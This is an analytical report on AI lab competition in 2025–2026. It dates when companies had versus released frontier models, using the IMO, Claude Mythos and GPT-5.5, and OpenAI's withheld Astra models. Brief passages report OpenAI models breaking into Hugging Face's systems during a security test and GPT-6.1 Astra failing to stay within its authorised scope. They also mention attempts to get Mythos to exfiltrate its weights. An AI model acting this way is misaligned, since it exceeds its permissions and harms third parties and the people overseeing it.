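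The comparison with GPT-4 suggests that closed developers' holding times have shortened. If they fell from 218 days to 114 while open developers' stayed the same, the internal lag shrank by about three and a half months more than the lag between public releases did. But two models from different companies are too few to establish a trend, and the 114-day figure depends on an assumed date.

Holding times matter most when the release lag is short. Kimi K3.1 Pro was released 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1, the model it matched. If Anthropic held Claude Fable 5.1 for 114 days after training and Moonshot held Kimi for 30, the internal lag was 148 days, more than twice the release lag.

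## The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad: two unreleased models tested on the same problems

Companies seldom publish the dates needed to correct a release lag for holding times. Another way to compare two developers is to give their unreleased models the same new test at the same time. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each tested an unreleased model on that month's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students. Both companies reported 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal, and announced their results two days apart.

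IMO contestants write full proofs for six problems, each worth seven points, in two sessions of four and a half hours each. Of the 630 contestants, 67 won gold medals, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad*. The problems were new, so neither company could have trained its model on them. Publicly available models that other researchers tested on the same problems scored below 40%, which suggests that both companies had models much stronger than those they had released.

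### How the companies ran the test

*Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's test. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reproduces posts by Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's project, describing OpenAI's test.

| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Advanced version of Gemini Deep Think | Experimental reasoning model |
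| Problems solved | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| Score | 35 out of 42 | 35 out of 42 |
| Conditions | Within the contest's 4.5-hour limit, in ordinary language | Two 4.5-hour sessions, in ordinary language, no tools or internet |
| Extra help | A collection of good solutions to other problems, general tips on IMO problems | None reported |
| Graders | IMO coordinators | Three former IMO medallists hired for the task |
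| Announcement | 21 July 2025 | 19 July 2025 |

Google's result was graded more independently. The IMO's coordinators marked the model's proofs by the same criteria as the students', and the IMO's president confirmed the score. OpenAI chose and paid its own graders, though all three had to agree on each score, and it posted the proofs online for anyone to check.

Outsiders still have to trust both companies' accounts of how the models produced the proofs. The IMO stated that its review of Google's answers did not cover the system or process behind them. TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* pointed out that nobody could test OpenAI's model before its release, and that an earlier OpenAI score had not held up well. OpenAI had claimed over 25% for its o3 model on a set of advanced mathematics problems, but Epoch AI later measured about 10%.

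The announcement dates had little to do with which model was ready first. *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* (Edwards, 2025) reports that the organisers had asked companies to wait until 28 July. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the board member he spoke to had asked only for a delay until after the award ceremony, and OpenAI announced on 19 July, after the ceremony. Google got permission to announce on 21 July. If it had waited until 28 July, it would have seemed nine days behind OpenAI. The tests can't have been more than a few days apart, because neither company could start before the students sat the exam and OpenAI had its result by 19 July.

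### What each company had before July

OpenAI's team has indicated roughly when its model reached this level. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Wei said that the ideas had started coming together about six months earlier, but the final push took only a couple of months. The core team of three relied on training systems and research from the rest of the company.

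About two months before the contest, Brown offered to bet a colleague that OpenAI would win gold. The colleague said there was no chance and that he would have given two-to-one odds against it. Sheryl Hsu, the third member of the team, thought a month or two beforehand that the model still had to improve quite a bit. She told Scientific American in *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) that she began to think gold was possible after an internal test late in the project, when the team let the model think for much longer.

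OpenAI therefore probably reached gold-medal level between mid-May and mid-July 2025. The team's members had a reason to say the project took two months, since that makes a small team look impressive, but the colleague's doubts support their account. Brown also wrote, in a post that Willison quotes, that people at leading AI companies usually know what is possible months before the public does, but that this result was brand new.

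Google has not given a comparable account. At the 2024 Olympiad, two specialised Google systems solved four problems and scored 28 points, a silver-medal result. Experts translated the problems into a formal language whose proofs a computer can check, and the systems ran for two to three days. Google would presumably have used a better general model if it had had one, so it probably reached gold-medal level between July 2024 and July 2025. A date late in that range is more likely because Google first announced Deep Think, the reasoning mode it used at the 2025 Olympiad, in May 2025.

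Given these ranges, Google could have reached gold-medal level up to a year before OpenAI, or OpenAI up to two months before Google. The exam results show only that both had reached it by mid-July.

The equal scores don't mean that the models were equally good, either. Problem 6 was far harder than the others, and no problem of intermediate difficulty separated two models that could solve the first five. OpenAI used a lot of computing power on problem 6, but its model eventually gave no answer. The scale is coarse for students too. Scientific American counted 26 who scored above 35, so about 40 of the gold medallists had the same score as the two models, and they were surely not all equally able.

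Differences in conditions could also have hidden a lead. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that measured ability can vary by several orders of magnitude with the resources and help a model gets. He noted that a school team would do much better if its leader could give hints, let the students work together or submit only the best of their answers. Google gave its model tips and OpenAI reported giving none, but neither company published how much computation it used. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* also mentions researchers who got solutions to five problems from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already public, by adding many extra steps. If those solutions are sound, the date a company had a gold-medal model depends on how much outside help is allowed.

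### Similar methods, few details

The two companies' methods sound broadly similar, since both used reinforcement learning and had their models explore several lines of reasoning in parallel. Most earlier reasoning models were trained on answers that could be checked easily, but a proof can take an expert hours to grade, which makes it hard to automate rewards for good proofs during training. OpenAI said it had made progress on such hard-to-verify tasks with general techniques that it could also use outside mathematics, but it wouldn't explain them in detail. Google said it had used new reinforcement learning techniques and trained its model on more theorem-proving data.

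Brown called Google's approach "a bit different" from OpenAI's, which doesn't establish whether the companies had found two techniques or two versions of one. Both had run the test before either announced its results, so neither could have been reacting to the other's announcement. They may still have shared ideas through published research or conversations between staff, so the results are not clear evidence of independent discovery.

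### From the exam to public release

Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think to subscribers paying $250 a month on 1 August 2025, 11 days after announcing its gold-medal result at the Olympiad. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025) describes the released model as a faster variation of the gold-medal model that performs at bronze-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad problems. Google gave the gold-medal model only to a small group of mathematicians and academics.

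OpenAI released GPT-5 six days later, but Hsu said that it didn't include the team's new work. Altman had already written that OpenAI would not release a model at this level for many months. A reader of the Redwood Research blog inferred that GPT-5 might be well behind OpenAI's internal models. Another OpenAI researcher, Jerry Tworek, later promised a "much better version" of the Olympiad model in the coming months, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*. The most plausible candidate for that release in 2025 is GPT-5.2, which came out on 11 December, 132 days after Google's release. OpenAI's *Advancing science and math with GPT‑5.2* (2025) called it the company's strongest model yet for mathematics and science.

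Neither public model clearly matched the unreleased model its developer had in July. Wizwand's *Mathematical Proof on IMO-ProofBench*, a leaderboard that collects results from elsewhere, lists scores on a set of proof problems created by Google DeepMind researchers. On the harder problems, Google's gold-medal model scored 65.7 and GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 35.7, though the list omits the more expensive Pro version of GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Deep Think's score of 76.7 appeared in March 2026, so by then Google had a better model than its Olympiad one.

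In July 2026, the investor Deedy Das reported that an OpenAI model had solved every problem on that year's Olympiad. If he used a public model, OpenAI had released a gold-medal-level model by then, probably no earlier than December 2025.

| What is compared | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | OpenAI's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on the 2025 problems | July 2025 | July 2025 | A few days at most, either way |
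| Announcement of the result | 21 July 2025 | 19 July 2025 | −2 days |
| First related public release | 1 August 2025 | 11 December 2025 (GPT-5.2, if it is the successor) | 132 days |
| First public model at gold-medal level | August 2025 to March 2026 | December 2025 to July 2026 | −3 to 11 months |

Release dates could therefore put OpenAI anywhere from three months ahead to 11 months behind, even though both companies passed the same exam in the same week. If they also reached that level at about the same time, the lag identity implies that any release lag came entirely from the difference in how long they held their models before release.

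### The 2026 Olympiad

The 2026 Olympiad in Shanghai could have shown whether OpenAI or Google had pulled ahead, but early reports included no officially graded result from either company. The first results came from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, which owns the social network RedNote. Both companies' models scored 42 out of 42, which no AI model had done before, according to Chen (2026) in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*.

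The conditions were clearer than in 2025. According to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), companies received the problems after the students had finished, had a fixed deadline and submitted their solutions to the organisers for grading. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) adds that the rules, as Xiaohongshu described them, banned people from giving hints, editing answers or choosing between several solutions. These conditions address some of Tao's objections, but neither company published enough detail to compare how much computing power or how many attempts the models used.

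These scores put an upper limit on how far Huawei and Xiaohongshu were behind OpenAI. If OpenAI reached gold-medal level no earlier than mid-May 2025, the other two reached it at most 14 months later. They may have reached it much sooner, since Xiaohongshu hadn't entered before and a perfect score is well above the 2025 gold-medal cutoff.

The 2026 exam was also too easy to rank the best models. Das reported perfect scores for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot and the start-up Axiom Math, but he had AI agents based on Claude grade the answers, so these results deserve less weight than the official ones. If they are right, six developers reached the maximum score and the exam cannot rank them. Harder problems would have left more room to separate the models. Asharq Al-Awsat cites a study in which every advanced model tested scored below 10% on 25 unpublished research problems.

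### What a series of exams could measure

Regular exams would narrow down when each developer reached a given level. Suppose an exam takes place every three months, and the leader first passes in January and the follower in July. The leader must have reached that level between October and January, and the follower between April and July, so the lead is between three and nine months. In general, the uncertainty is one exam interval in either direction. A yearly contest is therefore nearly useless for measuring a six-month lead, while a monthly exam would measure it to within a month.

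Other contests could fill some of the gaps. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) reported a result from a programming contest two months after the 2025 Olympiad. But a developer's lead in programming may differ from its lead in proofs, so a series of results would work best if they all came from one subject.

Each exam would also need many problems, from easy to extremely hard. Wei thought OpenAI's chances of gold depended partly on which problems came up, because its model was weaker at combinatorics. Six problems are too few to average out that kind of luck. The difficulty of the problems can also change which model scores higher. On the easier problems in IMO-ProofBench, DeepSeek's mathematics model scored 99 and Google's gold-medal model scored 89, but on the harder ones Google's model led 65.7 to 61.9.

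With enough problems, a single exam could give a rough estimate of the lead in months. If the leader scored 12 points more than the follower and had been improving by three points a month, the follower would be about four months behind. This only works if scores are comparable across exams. The cutoff for an Olympiad gold medal fell from 35 points in 2025 to 29 in 2026, so medals are a poor common scale. Organisers could instead run a few old, unchanged models on every new exam and adjust for any change in their scores.

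The hardest part would be getting companies to enter their best internal models. A company could decline to take part, enter a weaker model to hide its progress, or withdraw quietly after a bad result, as Tao warned. Organisers could prevent quiet withdrawals by publishing the list of entrants before anyone sees the problems, but they would need access to a company's internal records to know whether it had entered its best model.

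## Claude Mythos Preview: in internal use six weeks before it was announced

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its staff could use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, one of its strongest models, from 24 February. It announced the model 42 days later, on 7 April. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the OpenAI model most likely to match it, on 23 April. Depending on which dates are compared, Anthropic was anywhere from 58 days ahead of OpenAI to 47 days behind.

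### From early signs to limited release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the announcement, reports that early signs during training suggested the model would be very capable. Anthropic had let staff start using previous models as soon as tests during training looked satisfactory, but it restricted this one to a small group for 24 hours while researchers ran about a dozen quick checks. They gave it a week's worth of real requests from the company's coding tools, for example, and security specialists tried to get it to steal its own weights. The researchers found no evidence that the model had coherent harmful goals, and Anthropic opened it to wide internal use on 24 February.

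On 7 April, Anthropic made the model available only to selected organisations that maintain important software, and only for defensive security work. It said the main reason was that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic's safety policy didn't require the restriction. Cost may also have been a factor, since a draft announcement that leaked in March described the model as expensive to run.

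The date for Claude Mythos Preview is better evidence than the dates in the earlier cases. Anthropic gave the exact day, said what happened on it, and published both within six weeks. OpenAI gave only a month for GPT-4, Amodei gave a three-month range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the October 2023 date for OpenAI's reasoning work depends on a recollection.

Anthropic also had little to gain from choosing 24 February. Its revised safety policy took effect that day and required its regular risk reports to cover an internal model that poses significantly more risk than its public ones. Readers could therefore ask why the report that apparently came out with the policy hadn't covered Mythos. Anthropic also admits that its 24-hour review missed the most worrying behaviour, which staff discovered only by using the model.

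The date is still slightly ambiguous because the small group had the model before everyone else did. But that changes the count by only a day or so, whereas GPT-4's date was ambiguous by months.

### What Anthropic left out

The system card doesn't give the date training ended. Anthropic must have finished pretraining before 24 February, because the version it reviewed had already been through some reinforcement learning. But it was still training the model after that date, and adjusted the training several times after staff saw a few dozen significant incidents. Nearly all of these involved earlier versions. Training as a whole therefore ended between 24 February and 7 April.

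The leak may not narrow this range. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported on 26 March that Anthropic had left a draft blog post about Mythos in a publicly searchable data store. According to The Decoder (2026), its subtitle began "We have finished training a new AI model". But Anthropic wrote the draft to publish later, so the claim only had to be true when the post was published. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company was still "developing" the model.

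The 114-day holding time mentioned earlier is based on training having ended in mid-February. That could be right for pretraining or for the first usable version, but not for the model Anthropic gave its partners in April.

Anthropic also doesn't say how much the model improved between February and April. Based on automated tests, it considered an earlier version about as capable as the final one in risky areas of biology. Another early version rediscovered four of the five main insights in an unpublished machine-learning project, while Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then, rediscovered two. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the version released to partners was much stronger at cybersecurity than an early one. None of these early versions has a published date, so any of them could be newer than the one staff received on 24 February.

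### When OpenAI had GPT-5.5

OpenAI opened GPT-5.5 to paying ChatGPT users on 23 April and to software developers a day later. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, had access to two pre-release checkpoints from 2 to 9 April and found the model to be the best, or among the best, on its tests of expert biological knowledge. OpenAI therefore had a strong version of GPT-5.5 at least 21 days before release.

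OpenAI's staff also used GPT-5.5 before its release. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that the model helped improve the computer systems it runs on, and that an internal version helped find a new mathematical proof, but it doesn't date either. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the training data and methods, also without dates.

Press reports give a possible earlier date. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* describes a memo in which Altman told staff that OpenAI had finished pretraining a model codenamed Spud and that he expected to have a very strong model in a few weeks. *OpenAI Raises $122 Billion, Kills Sora and Reveals a Model Called Spud* (Law, 2026) dates the end of pretraining to 24 March. Both accounts rely on reporting by The Information, so they don't confirm each other.

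Spud was probably GPT-5.5, since OpenAI released it 30 days after that date. The blogger bayesiansapien (2026) also treats them as the same model in *GPT-5.5*, but these are personal notes and not strong evidence.

It is harder to accept that pretraining ended on 24 March, because SecureBio had its checkpoints only nine days later. That leaves very little time for post-training, which had taken OpenAI months with GPT-4. Perhaps pretraining ended somewhat earlier and the news came out on 24 March, or perhaps OpenAI began post-training a version of the model before pretraining finished.

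### Whether GPT-5.5 matched Mythos

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April that Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, in three of ten attempts. Mythos completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

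In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and a newer checkpoint of Mythos. Epoch AI treats that checkpoint as the version Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April.

| Test | Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | Mythos Preview, April version | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-step network attack, completed attempts | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
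| Second simulated attack, completed attempts | None | 3 of 10 | None |
| Index of about 15 security tests | Close to GPT-5.5 | About 7 months ahead of trend | 2 to 3 months ahead of trend |
| CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws | Not reported | 83% | 81.8% |

GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack as often as the earlier Mythos checkpoint and half as often as the newer one. With only ten attempts per model, the gap between GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos could easily be chance. If the two were equally likely to succeed, nine successes in 20 attempts would still split six to three or more unevenly over a third of the time. The second simulation is stronger evidence of a difference, since only the newer Mythos completed it.

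The table uses Epoch AI's index, which mostly measures how well a model can exploit a known flaw. The trend starts in early 2025. Adjusted for release dates, the April Mythos was about four months of typical progress ahead of GPT-5.5. That estimate is rough, because the 90% intervals run from three to 13 months ahead of trend for Mythos and one to five for GPT-5.5.

Other tests separate the models less clearly. Epoch AI considers CyberGym nearly saturated, so the one-point difference there means little. AISI's six longest individual tasks can't show which model is better either. The newer Mythos succeeded every time on all six. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth when AISI removed a limit on how much text it could process.

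Mythos's lead in finding flaws, as opposed to exploiting them, may have been small. Major software companies reported far more serious flaws after Anthropic gave its partners access, but the partners were also spending much more to find them. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos found only one minor flaw. Curl's lead developer saw no sign that it found more than earlier AI tools had.

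There is less evidence for comparing GPT-5.5 with Mythos outside security. OpenAI's launch comparison leaves out Mythos but includes Claude Opus 4.7, a public Anthropic model. On a set of real programming problems, Opus 4.7 scored 64.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%. On a test of working from a computer's command line, GPT-5.5 scored 82.7% and Opus 4.7 scored 69.4%. GPT-5.5 may therefore have matched Mythos in some kinds of work and not in others.

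On this evidence, GPT-5.5 is a reasonable match for an early version of Mythos, but probably not for the April version's ability to exploit flaws. The figures below assume that the February version was equal to GPT-5.5.

### Four ways to count the lead

| Start for Anthropic | End for OpenAI | Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|
| First wide internal use of Mythos, 24 February | Release of GPT-5.5, 23 April | 58 days |
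| Announcement of Mythos, 7 April | Release of GPT-5.5, 23 April | 16 days |
| First wide internal use of Mythos, 24 February | First dated outside test of GPT-5.5, 2 April | At most 37 days |
| General release of Claude Fable 5, 9 June | Release of GPT-5.5, 23 April | −47 days |

The last row is negative because GPT-5.5 was available to the public 47 days before Fable 5. The row uses Fable 5 in place of Mythos Preview because Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to partners in April. Fable 5 is related to Mythos Preview but not identical to it. Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it released at the same time, as two configurations of a new model. Mythos 5 is also somewhat better than Mythos Preview, scoring 36.7% compared with 29.2% on a test of complete, multi-stage security tasks.

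The sign changes because Anthropic waited much longer than OpenAI between using a model and releasing one. From first internal use of Mythos to the release of Fable 5 was 105 days. OpenAI is known to have had GPT-5.5 for 21 days before release. The lag identity gives

−47 + 105 − 21 = 37 days.

Starting from the announcement gives the same answer, because the 42 days between internal use and announcement replace the 105:

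16 + 42 − 21 = 37 days.

Anthropic's choice of how to release Mythos therefore changed the public lead by 63 days without changing when either company had its model. Anthropic had an internal lead of at most 37 days, but it held its model 84 days longer before releasing it than OpenAI is known to have held GPT-5.5, so it came second in public.

The 37-day figure is the best answer to which company had such a model first, and by how much. It is a maximum because OpenAI must have had the checkpoints before it gave them to SecureBio. If OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-5.5 on 24 March, its staff can't have had a finished version before then, so the internal lead was between 28 and 37 days. If pretraining ended earlier, the lead could have been shorter. Without the Spud reports, the public dates don't rule out OpenAI having had GPT-5.5 before 24 February.

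The figure also depends on when each model reached the level in question. For example, if the first Mythos checkpoint AISI tested was from 15 March, and earlier ones were clearly worse than GPT-5.5, Anthropic's lead would shrink to 18 days. The lead would grow if the checkpoints SecureBio tested were not yet as good in other areas as the model OpenAI released. SecureBio tested only biology, so its results can't show whether this was the case.

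An internal lead matters most if a company can use the model to do its research faster. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. But the company judged that this less than doubled the overall pace of its research, partly because experiments still needed computing power. The fourfold figure also overstates what staff gained from 37 days with Mythos, because they could have used earlier models without it.

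The 58-day figure instead measures how long Anthropic's staff had such a model before anyone could buy one from OpenAI. Because it compares an internal date with a release date, it is only an upper limit on how far OpenAI was behind.

Anthropic officially announced Mythos 16 days before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, a public model of roughly similar ability. This gap matters for Anthropic's plan to give defenders a head start. If GPT-5.5 had fully matched Mythos, defenders would have had just over two weeks before attackers could use a similar model. They probably had longer, because the April Mythos was better at exploiting flaws and OpenAI blocked some risky security requests from ordinary users while giving verified defenders more freedom.

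If OpenAI had closed the four-month gap on Epoch AI's index at the usual pace, a later OpenAI model would have matched the April Mythos around August. Counting from 7 April, the lead in exploiting flaws would then have been four to five months. This is an extrapolation from one index with wide margins of error, but it shows how much the estimated lead depends on which version of Mythos a rival has to match.

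The −47-day figure is right for a customer who wanted to know when a model of this kind went on general sale, but it's a poor guide to which company was ahead in research. It also doesn't show that OpenAI's public models were better at everything that spring, since Opus 4.7 beat GPT-5.5 on some programming problems.

### What OpenAI could have learned from Mythos

Outsiders heard of Mythos before Anthropic announced it. On 26 March, a spokesperson confirmed to Nolan that the company was testing its most capable model yet and called it "a step change". Some customers already had access. By the definition used here, the disclosure date is 26 March, 12 days before the announcement. SecureBio had its GPT-5.5 checkpoints a week later.

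OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.5 in response to the leak, because it had reportedly finished the most expensive part of the work two days earlier and must have planned it well before that. At most, the leak could have affected the last few weeks of post-training or the choice of release date.

That makes GPT-5.5 look more independent than the reasoning models that followed o1, but the dates don't show how long OpenAI took to rediscover a technique. Anthropic attributes Mythos's unusually large improvement to specific advances by its researchers, and it keeps those advances secret. OpenAI could have found the same advances, found different ones, or reached a similar level by training a larger model with methods both companies already had.

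## OpenAI's withheld models of 2026: leads without a release date

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, but it released a related model to the public within four months of first using it. OpenAI's withheld models of 2026 are harder to date. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September after delaying it over security concerns. By the end of November, it still hadn't released a stronger model that had produced hundreds of mathematical proofs. It also shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. A model with no release date has no release lag, so the usual measures of a lead leave it out.

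### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first confirmed Astra's name in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which credited ten new results to an internal version of its "next major model". Willison (2026) linked to the announcement on 1 August. In the days before, Altman had shown Astra to politicians and regulators in Washington, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra*. OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September, so it had Astra for at least 33 days before release.

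The true figure must be higher, because OpenAI had already used Astra to find the ten results, help write them up and translate them into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI also mentions in the announcement that an unreleased model disproved a well-known geometry conjecture in May. If that was an early Astra, OpenAI held it for at least three months, but it could have been a different model.

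Security concerns explain part of the wait. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its safety policy. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was at that level.

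Earlier that summer, during a security test, other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, including some of Astra's training. OpenAI acknowledges in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it delayed parts of Astra's development and release. But the two weeks can't be subtracted from the 33 days, because the pause may have begun before 1 August and OpenAI kept working on other parts of Astra.

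The September release was also incomplete, because the public version of Astra refuses advanced security tasks, such as writing code to prove that a flaw is exploitable. OpenAI planned to offer these abilities to a small group of testers first and to more defenders later. So 3 September is the right release date for most uses of Astra, but not for its advanced security abilities, which helped delay the release.

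### The model behind the mathematical proofs

OpenAI has given more exact dates for its stronger model. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company had been training it since 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI set it to work on the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. On 5 September, it produced a solution to the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI announced the result on 8 September and called the model "significantly more capable" than Astra.

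OpenAI almost certainly didn't build the model from scratch in eight days, so 28 August probably marks the start of a late stage of training. That day, OpenAI restarted a large reinforcement learning run it had held back over safety concerns. The company hasn't said whether this run produced the mathematics model. If it did, OpenAI had probably finished pretraining the model before 28 August.

The model was still not public on 29 November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI had held it for at least 85 days by then, counting from the solution on 5 September. The time since the end of training is shorter but unknown, because OpenAI was still training the model on 8 September and hasn't said when it finished.

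The Navier–Stokes result doesn't show how much better the model is than Astra, because OpenAI spent so much on it. The group that found the solution had about 10,000 agents working at once, and the work on this problem took about 130 billion output tokens, which would cost $6.5 million at Astra's public price. The ten results in August took about $2,000 worth of tokens in total, at the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous top model. Noam Brown wrote at the time that OpenAI had not yet solved any Millennium problems, but that it hadn't spent much on each problem. Astra might have done much better with a budget of millions of dollars.

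The results OpenAI published on 6 October are better evidence of the model's own ability. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. The average result took far less computation, equivalent to about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro.

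It is unclear whether a rival had matched the model, because Anthropic also had an unreleased mathematics model. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that a research version of Claude had greatly improved on decades-old work related to the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem. An Anthropic researcher called OpenAI's October release "obviously the most significant moment in mathematical history", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. The remark suggests that Anthropic had nothing comparable, but one employee may not know everything the company has.

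OpenAI began its attempt on the Millennium problems after its staff heard a misleading rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two of them. OpenAI later traced the rumour to Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. Training had already begun, so the rumour can't have affected whether OpenAI had such a model, but it did affect when the company tried it on these problems. The date of a first demonstration can therefore depend on when somebody thinks to run the test.

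The two efforts may not have been fully independent. Buckmaster suggested OpenAI's model might have drawn on his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this. It says nobody there saw the pair's work before publication, and that it accessed no specific user's data to solve the problem. But it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

### How far mathematicians have checked the proofs

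The proofs can substitute for a public test of the model only if they are correct. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution with a version in Lean, but a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that this version doesn't match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code still solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

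Mathematicians also disagree about whether OpenAI solved the right problem. Scientific American explains that the solution meets the official wording but relies on an outside force acting on the fluid, which many experts don't imagine as part of the problem.

Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the October manuscripts after a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a formal check in Lean.

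About 42% of the main results had a Lean version in October, and Infobae reported the same figure at the end of November. Lean can check whether a proof is logically sound, but not whether the result is new or important. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would make its success rate easier to judge.

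OpenAI has been less open about a later result. On 26 October, it claimed to have a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of modern physics, but kept it private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Until outsiders can read the proof, it adds little evidence about OpenAI's lead.

OpenAI probably had an exceptionally strong mathematics model by September, even if many of the unchecked proofs fail. Such failures would matter more for judging how far ahead of Astra the model was.

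### GPT-6.1 Astra and a model OpenAI switched off

Much less is known about GPT-6.1 Astra. In late September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI therefore had a testable version by late September, but may have had it earlier. The model's status since September is unclear, and outsiders can't tell whether a rival has matched it.

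GPT-6.1 Astra could be the mathematics model, or a version of it. OpenAI has not disclosed the mathematics model's name, and in August it held back the large training runs it had intended for future versions of Astra. This is speculation, but if it's right, treating the two as separate models would count the same lead twice.

Fortune (2026) reports that another unreleased and unnamed OpenAI model played a key role in the Hugging Face attack, and that OpenAI has since deactivated it. A list of public releases would miss any lead that model represented, because the model never got a release date.

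### What an index of public models records

On Epoch AI's index, Astra scored 167 and Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released two days earlier, scored 165. The best score on the index has been rising by 14 to 15 points a year, so OpenAI's two-point advantage equaled about seven weeks of progress.

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis has another index, which reverses the order. It gave Fable 5.1 a score of 65.7 and Astra 61.2, according to the launch table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Willison quotes the company as saying that Astra also trailed Meta's newly released Muse Spark 1.3. Astra did better on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where it scored 97.6% and Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Fable 5.1 led by 65.0% to 57.2% when both models could use tools. So before Astra was released, a rival had arguably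 matched it in general ability, but not in mathematics.

Neither index includes the companies' unreleased models. If those models had scores on the same scale, a version of the lag identity would apply:

internal gap = public gap + leader's unreleased gain − follower's unreleased gain.

The unreleased gain is how far a company's best internal model outscores its best public one. If OpenAI's mathematics model would score five points more than Astra, and Anthropic's research version of Claude would score four points more than Fable 5.1, OpenAI's two-point public lead would become an internal lead of 2 + 5 − 4 = 3 points, or about 11 weeks. If Anthropic's unreleased gain were eight points instead, Anthropic would be ahead by one point. These gains are invented, but five points is only about four months of progress at the usual rate, so an ordinary difference in what the companies hold back could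 easily outweigh a seven-week public lead.

Releasing a model doesn't necessarily close the gap between a company's public and internal models. OpenAI had already been training the mathematics model for six days when it released Astra on 3 September.

### Safety pauses and usable leads

Delaying the release of a working model for safety reasons doesn't change a company's internal lead, but pausing training can shorten it, because a pause delays the next model and gives rivals time to catch up.

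OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August. If this was the same run, and it was otherwise ready to start by 18 August, the pause delayed it by at least ten days. If that run also produced the mathematics model, the Navier–Stokes solution could have come ten days sooner.

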